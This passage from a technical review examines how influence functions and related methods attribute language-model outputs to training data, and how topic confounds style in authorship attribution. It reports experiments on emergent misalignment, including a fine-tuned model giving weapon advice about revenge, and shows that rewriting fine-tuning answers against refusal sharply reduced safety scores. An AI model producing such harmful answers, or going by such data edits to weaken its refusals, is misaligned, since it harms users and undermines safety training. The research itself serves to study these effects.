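Such a filter leaves only passages that share words with the output, so an influential passage with different wording never gets a score. If two outputs have different top passages, the influence function may have distinguished them, or the filter may have supplied different candidates. If an experimenter used this method and found that influential documents resemble the output, that resemblance would be a result of the filter.

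Grosse and colleagues therefore took most of their results from unfiltered data. They compressed the gradients of many outputs so that they could compute influence scores for all of them in one pass over the training passages. They estimated that for most outputs they needed to scan about 5 million random passages to find ten as influential as the filter's top ten, and they scanned at least 10 million. They kept the filter for questions about memorisation, because a copied passage has to share words with its source. Apart from famous passages, they found no clear case of the assistant copying a whole sentence.

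### Why the loss on a whole passage can favour style

Even without a filter, the quantity being explained affects which documents come out on top. The usual choice is the loss on the whole output, which is a sum over its tokens:

loss(output) = −Σₜ log p(token t | the tokens before it).

The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, so a document's influence on the output is the sum of its influences on each token. A document can get a high score from a large effect on a few important tokens or from small effects on many unimportant ones.

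The earlier passage about the Moon has 22 words. If an astronomy table raises the log-probability of "3,475" by 0.06 and affects no other word, while a children's book about Jupiter raises that of each of the other 21 words by 0.004, the book's total is 0.084. The book therefore ranks above the table, although it contains no information about the Moon.

The predictable words of a stock phrase add little to an influence score because of gradient saturation. The words that matter most are those another writer might well have chosen differently, and such choices are roughly what people mean by style.

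Giving style this much weight is reasonable if the question is why the model wrote the passage as it did, but it misleads someone who wants to know where the figure came from or why the model has some general trait.

The choice of parameters has a similar effect. Grosse and colleagues recomputed the scores for the statement that inflation is often measured using the Consumer Price Index, using only a third of the layers at a time. The top passage contained the phrase "Consumer Price Index" when they used the upper or lower third. With the middle third, the top passage discussed the trade deficit, personal income and consumer confidence but didn't mention the index.

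### Measuring one trait instead of the whole text

Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, replace the loss on the output with a measure of a single concept. They represent the concept as a direction v in the activations of one layer. The dot product of v with the activations a(output) shows how strongly the concept is present, and the influence of a training document z becomes

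∇(v · a(output))ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z).

Only the first factor differs from the one in the ordinary influence function. A document no longer scores highly just because it makes the exact wording of the output more probable. However, the user has to know in advance which trait to look for and have a vector that represents it.

Kowal and colleagues tested this on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad answer makes it behave badly in unrelated conversations. They fine-tuned two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, on four datasets of medical advice, opinions, computer code and school mathematics. Half the answers in each dataset were acceptable and half were harmful or wrong.

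One fine-tuned model, asked about revenge, gave advice on buying and using a weapon and also mentioned identity checks, privacy and free speech. To see what the influential training examples had in common, Kowal and colleagues grouped them with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into features people can often interpret. When they measured influence on the ordinary loss, the top groups concerned legal terms, tax relief and culinary experiences. When they used a vector for "evil" instead, the top groups concerned slavery and race relations, conspiracy theories, the apocalypse and crime, and their influence came mostly from the harmful half of the data. The vector scores measure changes in activation and the loss scores measure changes in log-probability, so it means little that the top group's score was nearly 2,000 times higher with the vector.

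To test the scores beyond this single case, Kowal and colleagues deleted the highest-scoring examples from each dataset, fine-tuned the model again, and had another language model rate its answers for evil from 0 to 100. Deleting the examples chosen with the concept vector lowered the rating more than deleting those chosen with the ordinary loss. They also fine-tuned on only the most influential examples. On insecure code, the full dataset gave a rating near 1, and a small subset of high-scoring examples gave a rating about ten times as high. The high-scoring examples therefore did change the trait.

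The experiment separates the trait from topic and format better in some datasets than in others. Both halves of each dataset contain answers to the same kinds of question, so topic can't explain much. Style is harder to rule out, because a method that selected for an aggressive tone would do well on data like the opinions dataset. In the examples from that dataset, the acceptable answers are cautious and explain that an AI has no personal opinions, whereas the harmful ones make confident claims backed by invented statistics.

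In the mathematics dataset, the right and wrong answers look much more alike. Kowal and colleagues' simplest method, which ranks examples by the dot product of their activations with the concept vector, sometimes failed completely to find the harmful examples. Gradient-based methods were more reliable. This is some evidence that gradients can identify data that produces a trait without displaying it.

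### Reasoning compared with facts

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used EK-FAC to test whether models reason by retrieving answers they have seen. They studied two versions of Cohere's Command R, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 reasoning questions. The reasoning questions involved two-step arithmetic, the slope of a line through two points, or simple linear equations. Ruis and colleagues scored 5 million pretraining documents for every answer.

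The 500 most influential documents included one containing the answer for 55% of the smaller model's factual questions and 30% of the larger model's. For reasoning questions, the answer appeared only twice for the smaller model and never for the larger one, although a search found some of the answers, or steps towards them, elsewhere in the 5 million documents. The influential documents for these questions often showed a method instead. For the 20 questions about slopes, the top 100 documents included code or a formula for calculating a slope in 16 cases with the smaller model and all 20 with the larger.

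Ruis and colleagues also compared the scores of all 5 million documents between pairs of questions. The scores tended to be correlated when both questions required the same type of reasoning, so a document that helped with one slope problem usually helped with another. For most pairs of factual questions, the scores were not correlated. They conclude from this that the models learn procedures from documents and apply them to new numbers.

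But slope problems also share a subject and a layout, and the scores cover the whole written solution. In an arithmetic example from the study, the model's answer contains 21 words and 8 numbers. The words form phrases such as "let's multiply the result by", which would change little if the numbers were different. By the argument about summed loss, any document written like a worked solution could gain influence on all the arithmetic answers.

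Ruis and colleagues tested this possibility by repeating the experiment with control questions that looked like the reasoning questions but required no reasoning, and the correlation mostly disappeared. They also found little correlation between different types of reasoning, although a general preference for step-by-step mathematics should have produced some. When they examined individual pairs of questions, they attributed some of the correlation to the formatting of the steps and most of it to the procedure, so formatting was probably not the main cause.

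The controls separate reasoning from superficial similarity better than they separate a procedure from its subject, because a document that shows how to calculate a slope is also about slopes. To separate these, one could look for influential documents that use the same calculation under another name, such as the average speed between two points in time.

Ruis and colleagues did not test the effect of removing pretraining documents. They did run a removal test on fine-tuning data for the 7-billion-parameter model, where deleting the documents EK-FAC ranked highest lowered accuracy significantly more than deleting random documents or those chosen by gradient similarity. This supports EK-FAC as a method, but it doesn't show that the pages about slopes taught the models to calculate slopes. The 5 million documents were also only a sample of the pretraining data. Ruis and colleagues concede that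 the sample could be missing rarer and more influential documents, though they think this is unlikely for such simple mathematics.

### Whether different methods agree

If influence scores were just an expensive measure of text similarity, they would rank documents much as BM25 or an embedding model does. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, tested this with twelve methods from four families:

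- Four use gradients, including one with an approximate inverse Hessian.
- Three use the internal states of the model under study.
- Two use outside embedding models.
- Three use shared words, including BM25.

They fine-tuned seven models, ranging from 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters, on five tasks: general instructions, mathematics, code, reading comprehension and fact tracing. For each of the 35 combinations of model and task, they compared the methods on 1,000 random training documents, using three kinds of measure.

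**Representational alignment** is the extent to which two methods agree on which documents are similar. Each method turns every document into a list of numbers, and comparing these lists gives a table of similarities between all pairs of documents. The main measure, centred kernel alignment, is essentially the cosine between two methods' tables and ranges from 0 to 1.

**Functional alignment** is the correlation between two methods' rankings of all the documents for the same output.

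**Cross-method predictability** is how accurately a simple classifier can predict which of two documents one method ranks higher, given the difference between their scores under the other method. Random guessing would be right half the time.

Gradient methods strongly resembled each other on the first and third measures, as did the two embedding models. On full rankings, only the embedding models clearly agreed. Methods from different families agreed little on any measure, and the rankings of gradient methods and embedding models were negligibly correlated. Predictability was consistently above 0.75 only for pairs from the same family. Among pairs from different families, it exceeded 0.65 only when an embedding method was paired with a method based on shared words. These results were similar across models and tasks.

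Schoenegger and Roth find it notable that gradient methods with and without the Hessian had high predictability but almost no correlation in their full rankings. They infer that methods can agree on which of two documents matters more while disagreeing on the overall order. This seems doubtful, because agreement on pairs and correlation between full rankings are closely related for a single output. If two rankings put 75% of pairs in the same order, their Kendall correlation, one of those used in the study, is 0.5. But the classifier is fitted separately for each output, and with a single input it can in effect only follow the first method's order or reverse it, so two exactly opposite rankings would have a predictability close to 1. The methods could therefore show high predictability and no average correlation if they agreed on some outputs and ranked documents in reverse on others. In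 that case, one would be a poor substitute for the other.

Schoenegger and Roth also read the five nearest documents under four of the methods, in 60 comparisons. Many of the training prompts assign the model a persona or repeat the same instructions, and BM25 often matched documents on this template text even when the tasks had little in common. Their version of BM25 may exaggerate the problem, because it treats two documents as similar if they share words with the same other documents, as documents written from one template do.

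Gradient similarity more often grouped documents by what the answer does. For example, it grouped refusals of unsafe requests with statements of the model's knowledge cutoff, although the two share neither topic nor wording. Format also affected the grouping. In one mathematics comparison, the nearest documents all broke the problem into parts, as the test document did. In some code comparisons, the nearest documents contained only a block of code, like the test document.

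These results show that gradient-based scores differ from text similarity, but not which family of methods comes closer to identifying the causes of an output, because Schoenegger and Roth didn't check the rankings by removing data and retraining models. Two methods can disagree because one finds causes and the other doesn't, or because both are mostly noise. The random choice of documents makes noise more likely, since most of the 1,000 probably have little effect on any given output and their order hardly matters.

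One method in the comparison ranks documents by the similarity of their hidden states, the model's internal activations, at the last token. It comes from *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2025), in which Li, Zhao and colleagues found that it outperformed influence functions. Kowal and colleagues cite the same paper for the point that a document can have a large influence score but a negligible effect on the model's behavior.

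Similarity inside the model did well in one of Kowal and colleagues' retraining tests. They fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on OpenAssistant, a collection of volunteer-written conversations, a few of them toxic. Training on all of it raised the model's score for following instructions from 38 to 67, and its rating for evil from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. They used each method to choose the safest part of the data. The best result came from the dot product with the concept vector, which needs no gradients and ran about 20 times faster than the influence function. When trained on the 5% of the data that this method rated safest, the model still scored 67 for following instructions, and its rating for evil was 0.8. The differences in the evil rating are small, and the mathematics dataset shows that the same method can fail when harmful data doesn't look harmful.

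## Retraining without a grammatical pattern or a fact

A list of influential documents is easier to judge if the experimenter knows in advance which documents taught the model something. Sindlinger and colleagues arranged this by taking a grammatical pattern or a fact out of the training data and training a second model without it. The experiment has four steps:

1. Choose a property and split the training sentences into those that have it and those that don't.
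2. Train one model on all the sentences and another only on the sentences without the property.
3. Test both models on correct sentences and nearly identical incorrect ones. Keep the queries for which the full model prefers the correct sentence and the filtered model doesn't.
4. For each remaining query, rank the training sentences by influence and count how many of the top ten have the property.

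In the fact-tracing benchmarks, a true source only had to state the fact. Here, step 3 means that the removed sentences also made a difference as a group, unless the two models differ for some other reason.

The four grammatical patterns depend on a few words or on a rare type of sentence, so they are fairly easy to remove. The accuracies below are for models trained on 5.6 billion tokens, and guessing would score 50%.

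| Pattern | Correct | Incorrect | Full model | Filtered model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there are" | There are few cars. | There are all cars. | 98.1% | 91.3% |
| Words like "anymore", which usually need a negation or a question | I'm not playing anymore. | I'm playing anymore. | 86.0% | 54.0% |
| Question words next to their noun | Which girls ran? | Which ran girls? | 58.7% | 44.5% |
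| Reflexive pronouns | The boy hurt himself. | The boy hurt herself. | 75.0% | 49.9% |

Sindlinger and colleagues also trained models on datasets of 68 million, 130 million and 1.3 billion tokens from Common Corpus, a collection of public-domain and openly licensed documents. All the models use the design of GPT-2, an early language model. They have 125 million parameters, or 356 million for the largest dataset.

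For facts, they used a benchmark of 7,731 relations, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland, and kept those whose two names occur together in at least ten training sentences. They counted a fact as learned only if the model ranked the right answer first in three different wordings. To make the filtered corpus, they removed every sentence containing both names, and sentences containing only one if that name was not too common. Because Common Corpus covers few of these facts, they trained another pair of models on Wikipedia.

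Removing the sentences about facts had a surprisingly small effect. Accuracy fell from 18.8% to 15.1% on Common Corpus and from 20.5% to 17.3% on Wikipedia. On Common Corpus, only the full model answered correctly for 52 facts, and only the filtered model did for another 30. On Wikipedia, the numbers were 261 and 158. Sindlinger and colleagues suggest that filtering can help by removing competing answers. For example, a model may be more likely to name Prague as the capital of the Czech Republic once sentences about Warsaw are removed. But they trained each model only once, and the two models in a pair received their sentences in different orders. The models therefore probably differ on some of the 52 and 261 facts by chance, and for those facts even a perfect attribution method shouldn't be expected to identify the removed sentences.

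Two of the grammatical tests gave much cleaner results. With "there are", the full model did better on 69 pairs and the filtered model on only one. With "anymore" and similar words, the counts were 33 and one. For reflexives they were 354 and 103, and for question words 191 and 49. The filter for question words was also inaccurate. In a check by hand, it caught 62% of the sentences with the pattern, and 62% of the sentences it caught had the pattern.

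### Subtracting what two sentences share

A training sentence can influence "I'm not playing anymore" because it is informal, because it is about games or because it contains "I'm". None of these has anything to do with the grammar of "anymore", and all of them would influence the incorrect sentence "I'm playing anymore" about equally. The influence contrast therefore subtracts one score from the other:

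contrast(z) = influence(z, correct sentence) − influence(z, incorrect sentence).

With the original influence function, this equals

(1/n) · (∇L(correct) − ∇L(incorrect))ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z),

so anything the two gradients have in common cancels out. Sindlinger and colleagues scale the gradients to length 1 first, which makes the cancellation approximate.

Suppose a chatty sentence about football has an influence of 0.30 on the correct sentence and 0.29 on the incorrect one. A line from a company report, "The firm does not operate there anymore", has influences of 0.12 and 0.03. The ordinary ranking uses only the influence on the correct sentence, so it puts the football sentence first. The contrast subtracts the second influence from the first, which gives the football sentence 0.01 and the company report 0.09 and reverses the order.

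In the experiment, the contrast made little difference for "there are", question words and facts, but for reflexives and "anymore" it turned up many more sentences with the pattern than the ordinary ranking did. An ordinary ranking can therefore place the relevant sentences below others that share only something else with the output. But most outputs have no incorrect version to compare with, so someone who wants to explain a joke or a paragraph of fiction would have to invent one that differs only in the property of interest.

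The contrast can also remove too much. "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself" both contain a reflexive, so the contrast partly cancels what the model learned about reflexives in general and leaves mostly the match between "boy" and "himself". A sentence like "The boy hurt his knee" could help the model learn that match, although it counts as a miss.

### How many of the removed sentences the scores found

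Sindlinger and colleagues compared gradient similarity, TrackStar and K-FAC, which is EK-FAC without its final correction. Each method ranked a sample of about 5 million sentences by influence contrast. The table gives precision at 10 for the models trained on 5.6 billion tokens.

| Pattern | Usable pairs | Gradient similarity | TrackStar | K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "There are" | 69 | 76.7% | 77.8% | 85.5% |
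| "Anymore" and similar words | 33 | 34.5% | 45.2% | 50.9% |
| Question words | 191 | 37.1% | 15.4% | 50.4% |
| Reflexives | 354 | 11.9% | 20.1% | 30.3% |

TrackStar did best on facts, with 35% on Common Corpus and 26% on Wikipedia. K-FAC was close behind, and gradient similarity was last. These figures understate how much of the removed data the methods found, because a sentence counted as a hit only if it contained both names, and the experiment had also removed many sentences with only one.

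The result for "anymore" is fragile. Judging the models by log-probability per token instead of total log-probability leaves only 8 usable pairs, and K-FAC's precision drops to 27.5%. For reflexives, the same change raises K-FAC's precision to 46.2%. K-FAC still comes first on all four patterns.

BM25, using the same kind of contrast to rank sentences, found reflexives with 100% precision, matched K-FAC on question words and did worse than K-FAC on everything else. Its perfect score follows from the experiment's design, because Sindlinger and colleagues removed reflexives by searching for the words themselves, and the two test sentences differ only in which reflexive they contain. BM25 therefore only has to return sentences with the right word. The contrast lowered BM25's score on facts, because subtracting "Paris is in Germany" from "Paris is in France" leaves little to search for except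 "France". BM25 did substantially better on facts when it used the correct sentence alone.

Some evidence also suggests that a method can find the removed sentences without finding causes. The influence methods found reflexives more often in the models trained on less data. Yet at 68 million tokens, removing the reflexives raised accuracy from 58.1% to 61.7%, so retraining gives no sign that those sentences helped overall in that case. For reflexives and question words at the largest size, precision was only slightly higher on pairs the model had learned from the removed sentences than on pairs it hadn't.

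### What the other influential sentences contain

Most of the sentences that K-FAC ranked highly but that lacked the full pattern had part of it. For "I'm not playing anymore", a sentence might contain a negation but no word like "anymore", or a word like "anymore" but no negation.

For facts in the Wikipedia model, 66% of K-FAC's top ten sentences contained only one of the two names, and 19% contained both. Others expressed the same relation with a different answer, or contained a phrase like "capital of" and neither name. About 22% were fragments without a finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues say these fragments rank highly because gradients are scaled to length 1, which gives a single name a lot of weight in a very short text.

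They describe most of the sentences without the full property as indirectly relevant. This is plausible, since a model could learn about "anymore" partly from other negations, but a similarity search would also return sentences with half a pattern. Deciding between these explanations requires removing such sentences and retraining.

Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, did this for 15 grammatical patterns. They trained five models with 67 million parameters on 2.4 million sentences from Wikipedia. For each pattern, they used EK-FAC to estimate how every training sentence affected the model's preference for correct sentences over incorrect ones. The quantity they explained was based on the margin

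m = log p(correct sentence) − log p(incorrect sentence),

which builds the contrast into the target.

They then set aside all the sentences that a filter identified as examples of the pattern, and took the 60,000 most influential of the rest, about 2.5% of the corpus. They retrained each model without these sentences, keeping the same starting parameters and the same order for the remaining data. For comparison, they removed 60,000 random sentences of similar length and word frequency, or the 60,000 that best matched the test sentences by BM25. Here are the accuracies for five of the patterns, tested on sentences that played no part in the ranking:

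| Correct example | Nothing removed | Random | BM25 | Influential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| There aren't many lights darkening. | 96.4% | 96.8% | 96.7% | 92.4% |
| Only Bill would ever complain. | 81.9% | 83.9% | 82.4% | 42.0% |
| No man has revealed more than 5 forks. | 74.6% | 72.5% | 74.3% | 40.1% |
| A lot of actresses that thought about Alice healed themselves. | 59.1% | 62.1% | 60.8% | 33.6% |
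| It's herself who Karen criticized. | 55.4% | 50.7% | 58.7% | 6.3% |

Removing the influential sentences lowered accuracy more than removing random ones for all 15 patterns in all five models, by a median of about 12 percentage points. Removing the sentences BM25 selected changed accuracy by less than two points for 11 of the 15 patterns, so shared words can't explain the effect. Removing the influential sentences for one pattern lowered accuracy on another by a median of only 0.3 points, so they weren't simply good training data in general.

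The influential sentences resembled the tests more in grammar than in vocabulary. Their BM25 scores were 15% to 33% higher than those of the random group, while the structures that define each pattern were typically 4.7 times as common as in that group. For the sentence about the actresses, one influential sentence was "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves." Like the test sentence, it has a plural reflexive that refers back past another noun, but it lacks the relative clause that the filter matches.

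Some of this evidence is less indirect than the name suggests. For agreement between words like "those" and their nouns, Dai and colleagues give the example "It is not positioned to compete with those products." This is an ordinary instance of the pattern, and the filter missed it only because "products" wasn't on its list of nouns. Dai and colleagues did not check a sample by hand to see how common such cases are.

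They also found that removing the influential indirect sentences did more damage than removing 60,000 direct examples of a pattern, in the five cases with enough examples to test. But this doesn't show that direct examples matter less, because they chose the direct examples at random and took the indirect ones from the top of a ranking.

The fall to 6.3% is far below the 50% that guessing would score, so the retrained models almost always preferred the incorrect sentence. If the scores have the right sign, removing the sentences that favour the correct form leaves those that favour the incorrect one, so accuracy can fall below chance. Dai and colleagues concede that for patterns the models had barely learned, removal may only shift preferences about the templates used to write the test sentences. This is still an effect of the training data, but it may have little to do with grammar in general.

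### What influence functions estimate in a neural network

Dai and colleagues showed that high-scoring sentences matter as a group. They don't claim that the scores predict how large the effect of a removal will be, and there are theoretical reasons to doubt it. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, traced the mismatch between influence estimates and leave-one-out retraining to five sources:

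1. Retraining starts from random parameters, but an influence function starts from the finished model. A network has many good solutions, and the two starting points can lead to different ones.
2. Practical methods add a constant λ to the diagonal of the Hessian so that it has an inverse. This has the same effect as a penalty for moving away from the finished model.
3. Developers usually stop training before the loss reaches a minimum. Much of the change after retraining may then come from further training on everything else.
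4. The influence function replaces a curved response with a straight line.
5. Software only approximates the product with the inverse Hessian.

In tests on classification, regression, image reconstruction and language modelling, the first three accounted for most of the mismatch. For most of the networks, the other two were at least ten times smaller. Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions give a fairly accurate answer to a different question. They call the quantity being estimated the proximal Bregman response function. It is the result of minimizing

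(1/n) · Σᵢ D(θ, θ̂; xᵢ) − ε · L(z; θ) + (λ/2) · ‖θ − θ̂‖²,

where θ̂ stands for the finished model's parameters and D measures how far the predictions on training example xᵢ have moved from the finished model's predictions. The middle term rewards doing worse on z. The other two terms keep the rest of the model's behaviour and its parameters close to where they were. This is also the proxy against which Grosse and colleagues checked EK-FAC.

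So the estimate concerns cause and effect, but it estimates the effect of making a finished model forget z, whereas leave-one-out retraining trains a model without z from the start. The results could differ if the model learned something from z early in training that helped it learn from later documents. A model trained without z might never have learned from those documents. A model made to forget z would keep most of what it learned from them, because the first term penalizes changes to its predictions on them.

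Bae and colleagues argue that this question is good enough for many purposes, such as finding mislabelled examples, and sometimes better, because the effect of extra training is just a nuisance. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, presents their version as a response to the original form's poor performance. But the reformulation mostly changes what the score means, and does little to bring it closer to showing what would have happened without a particular book.

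### Following the training run

Because training involves random choices, retraining doesn't give a single answer either. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) treats the result as a distribution of models. The effect of removing an example is then a change in this distribution, though not necessarily in its average. In a small regression task, removing one training point shifted the average prediction the most. Removing a different point shifted the average only modestly but made the predictions vary much more from run to run. A leave-one-out effect averaged over several runs would rank the second point too low.

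The best available answer to these objections is to follow the training run itself, a method called unrolled differentiation. It keeps track of r, an estimate of how far the parameters would differ at each step if z had been missing from the start. With learning rate η and B examples in each batch, the update is

rₜ₊₁ = (I − η·Hₜ) · rₜ + (η/B) · ∇L(z),

where Hₜ is the Hessian on the current batch, and the last term applies only at steps whose batch contains z. Each time the model trains on z, the missing push adds to the difference. In between, the other documents shrink the difference in directions where the loss curves upwards, because they pull both versions of the model towards the same place.

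This also shows where the ordinary influence function comes from. Late in a long run, the gradient and curvature may hardly change. Since z appears in a batch with probability B/n, the average pushes then add up to

(η/n) · (I + (I − ηH) + (I − ηH)² + …) · ∇L(z) = (1/n) · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z),

which is the parameter change in the original formula. The sum converges only if the curvature is positive and the learning rate is small enough. Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove a more general connection that doesn't need the loss to have a single minimum, which helps to explain why influence functions work at all in neural networks.

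Unrolling avoids the three largest problems on Bae's list. It begins with the original starting parameters, needs no penalty for moving away from the finished model, and stops when training stopped. But it still extrapolates from a small change in a document's weight to its complete removal, and it describes one run with one set of random choices. Mlodozeniec and colleagues therefore repeated it over many runs. With a small network trained on data about concrete, they predicted how a group of examples would change the distribution of outputs. The predictions were closer to the retrained models than the original models were, though this is a fairly weak test.

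They report that unrolling tends to beat influence functions in experiments but takes more computation. SOURCE (2024) approximates unrolling, and MAGIC (2025), the method that works backwards through a saved training run, is designed to compute it almost exactly. Sindlinger and colleagues say both may agree more closely with leave-one-out retraining, but did not test them because they don't scale well to many queries. Their results therefore count against the three methods they tested, which need less computation, but don't show how well unrolling would have recovered the removed sentences.

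In *STRIDE*, Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues (2026) estimate the influence of training documents without using parameter gradients. They draw overlapping random subsets of the training data, up to 1,000 in the largest experiment. For each subset, they learn a small adjustment to the model's activations that approximates the subset's effect. They then measure how each adjustment changes the loss on an output, and look for a small set of documents that would explain all the changes. On language models with 286 million to 1.4 billion parameters, the method had the highest linear datamodeling score of those they compared and was over 12 times faster than the strongest alternative.

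The score is good evidence that STRIDE can predict how retrained models rank in performance. STRIDE's causal basis is less direct than it sounds, because the adjustments come from making the finished model better at predicting each subset's documents while leaving its other predictions alone, rather than from retrained models. The method also assumes that a few documents account for most of the influence on an output. This is hard to reconcile with the estimates of Grosse and colleagues, in which the influence on some outputs was spread over very many passages.

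### Changing an example's weight or its content

Even a correct influence score might be useless if deleting or repeating the example has too little effect to notice. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, tested this on abstention, which means declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer. They fine-tuned four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters and used EK-FAC to find the 2.5% of training examples that should encourage abstention most and the 2.5% that should discourage it most. Then they retrained each model after doubling the weight of one group or deleting it.

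The effects were unstable, often no better than doing the same to random examples, and sometimes in the wrong direction. Varying the weight didn't produce a consistent pattern either. But when Luo and colleagues kept the prompts and replaced the answers, the models abstained more if the new answers were abstentions and less if they were attempts to answer. Both changes had a larger effect when made to influential examples than to random ones.

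They repeated the experiment with refusals of harmful requests on a 7-billion-parameter model. The table gives scores on HarmBench, a standard safety test where a higher score means a safer model. The model scored 0.841 when trained on the unchanged data.

| Change to the examples | Should encourage refusal | Should discourage refusal | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double their weight | 0.816 | 0.863 | 0.853 |
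| Delete them | 0.825 | 0.825 | 0.806 |
| Rewrite answers to favour refusal | 0.859 | 0.838 | 0.844 |
| Rewrite answers to oppose refusal | 0.416 | 0.584 | 0.631 |

Doubling the weight of the supposedly encouraging examples made the model slightly less safe, and doubling the weight of the discouraging ones made it slightly safer. Rewriting answers to oppose refusal had by far the largest effect, and the effect was larger for the examples with the highest influence than for random ones. But on another test of harmful requests, rewriting the most encouraging examples lowered the score from 0.792 to 0.334, barely more than rewriting random ones, which lowered it to 0.346.

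Luo and colleagues see this as evidence that influence scores find examples with leverage over a behaviour. That seems right, but the rewriting test measures what a model learns from new answers, so it can't show that the original answers caused anything. The scores may have identified the right kind of prompt without reliably identifying which answers made the model more likely to abstain. Examples at both ends of the ranking tended to involve unanswerable questions, as measured by the model's activations. One that should encourage abstention asks for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland, and one that should discourage it asks whether two pieces of music are similar "or not something you know".

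Removal worked much better for Dai and colleagues than for Luo and colleagues, possibly because Dai and colleagues measured a preference between two nearly identical sentences, while Luo and colleagues used the probability of an entire abstention, including its wording. Dai and colleagues also trained small models from scratch, whereas Luo and colleagues fine-tuned models that had already learned a great deal from data outside the experiment. Fine-tuning alone can't explain the failure, because Kowal and colleagues reduced a harmful trait by deleting influential fine-tuning examples, especially those chosen with a concept vector.

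## How topic passes for style in authorship attribution

None of these experiments measured style directly. Researchers who try to identify who wrote anonymous texts have developed ways to measure style, but have repeatedly found that their methods also measured subject matter. Their main task, authorship attribution, is to decide which of several candidates most likely wrote a text. In authorship verification, they decide whether the same person wrote two texts.

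### Measuring style

*On the Robustness of Authorship Attribution* (2013) points out that style is much harder to measure than subject. A few rare words usually reveal what a text is about, but style shows mostly in very frequent patterns. Ideally, these are patterns that authors produce without thinking and keep up throughout a text. Stylometry therefore works in almost the opposite way to BM25, which gives rare words the most weight.

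The classic patterns are the frequencies of function words, such as "the", "of" and "upon", which hold sentences together and carry little information about the subject. Mosteller and Wallace used them in 1963 to study the Federalist Papers, a series of essays from the 1780s supporting the proposed US constitution. Historians disagreed about whether Alexander Hamilton or James Madison had written twelve of them. Hamilton often wrote "upon", for example, and Madison hardly ever did. Mosteller and Wallace combined the evidence from many such words and assigned the disputed essays to Madison. Because both men were arguing for the same constitution in the same series, their subjects differed fairly little.

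Character sequences, or character n-grams, are all the runs of n characters in a text, including spaces and punctuation. Their frequencies reflect word endings such as "-ing", spellings such as "organisation" and habits of punctuation. To count part-of-speech patterns, a program labels each word as a noun, verb and so on, then counts sequences of labels. "The old dog slept" and "A new law failed" have the same pattern, although they share no words. Researchers also use simpler measures, such as average sentence length.

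A learned style embedding comes from a neural network trained to give texts by the same author similar lists of numbers and texts by different authors dissimilar ones. This training requires no definition of style, but it also lets the network use anything that helps tell authors apart.

### Burrows's Delta

Burrows's Delta is a standard way to compare texts by their most frequent words. It first standardises each word's frequency by subtracting the average across a collection of texts and dividing by the standard deviation. A value of 1 means that the text uses the word one standard deviation more often than average. Without this step, differences in very common words like "the" would swamp the rest. Delta is then the mean absolute difference between the standardised frequencies z of two texts, or of a text and an author's known work:

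Delta = (1/n) · Σᵢ |zᵢ(text) − zᵢ(author)|.

Here is an example with three words and two candidates:

| Word | Disputed text | Author A | Author B | Difference from A | Difference from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| will | 1.0 | 0.8 | −0.4 | 0.2 | 1.4 |
| and | −0.5 | −0.7 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| from | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Mean | | | | 0.23 | 0.83 |

A has the smaller Delta, so the method names A as the author.

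Now suppose that A did write the text, but on a historical subject with little reason to mention the future, so the value for "will" is −0.6 instead of 1.0. Delta rises to 0.63 for A and falls to 0.43 for B. The method now attributes the text to B, although A's habits haven't changed.

Each word matters less in a longer list. Wang (2023, revised 2026) reports in the survey *Authorship Identification Under Domain Shift* that most versions of Delta work best with the 1,000 to 2,000 most frequent words. But a list that long contains many words that depend on the subject. The method also needs a lot of text. According to one study Wang cites, reliable attribution of English novels takes samples of about 5,000 words, far longer than most chatbot answers.

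### Why identifying the author doesn't require style

Authors write about different things, so topic is a confound in authorship attribution: it varies with the author, and a system can identify the author from it. Altakrori, Cheung and Fung (2021), in *The Topic Confusion Task*, express the problem as a probability:

P(author | text) ∝ P(author) · Σ P(topic | author) · P(text | topic, author),

where the sum runs over topics. Style enters only through the last factor, which is the probability that this author, writing on this topic, would produce this text.

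Suppose two columnists write equally many columns in exactly the same style, but one writes about politics 90% of the time and the other 10% of the time. If an anonymous column is about politics, the probability that the first columnist wrote it is 0.9/(0.9 + 0.1), or 90%. A classifier trained on their columns could learn this from the vocabulary and name the right author nine times out of ten, even though their styles give no evidence of who wrote what.

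Topic can be a useful clue to authorship, for example when someone is investigating a threatening letter. But it fails when authors turn to a new subject. And because a system can identify authors by topic, high accuracy doesn't show that it has measured style.

### Function words and letters also vary with topic

The obvious solution is to use only features that seem unrelated to topic. In *Investigating topic influence in authorship attribution*, Mikros and Argiri (2007) tested whether 68 such features really were unrelated to topic. The features included the frequencies of ten function words and 32 letters, word and sentence length, and vocabulary richness. They measured these in 200 Greek newspaper articles by two authors, each of whom had written 50 about culture and 50 about politics.

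A classifier using these measurements identified the author of 96% of the articles. Topic couldn't have helped, because both authors had written about each topic equally often. But when Mikros and Argiri trained a classifier on the same measurements to identify the topic, it was right 79.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. If one author had written mostly about culture and the other mostly about politics, the first classifier could have used topic to tell them apart, and this would have looked like a difference in style.

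Mikros and Argiri then tested each measurement separately for differences between authors and between topics. Five of the ten function words differed significantly between the authors. Four of those five, roughly equivalent to "to", "will", "not" and "that", also differed between topics, and only "and" varied with the author alone. They suggest that function words reflect how complex a text's phrases are and how the text holds together, both of which may depend on its topic.

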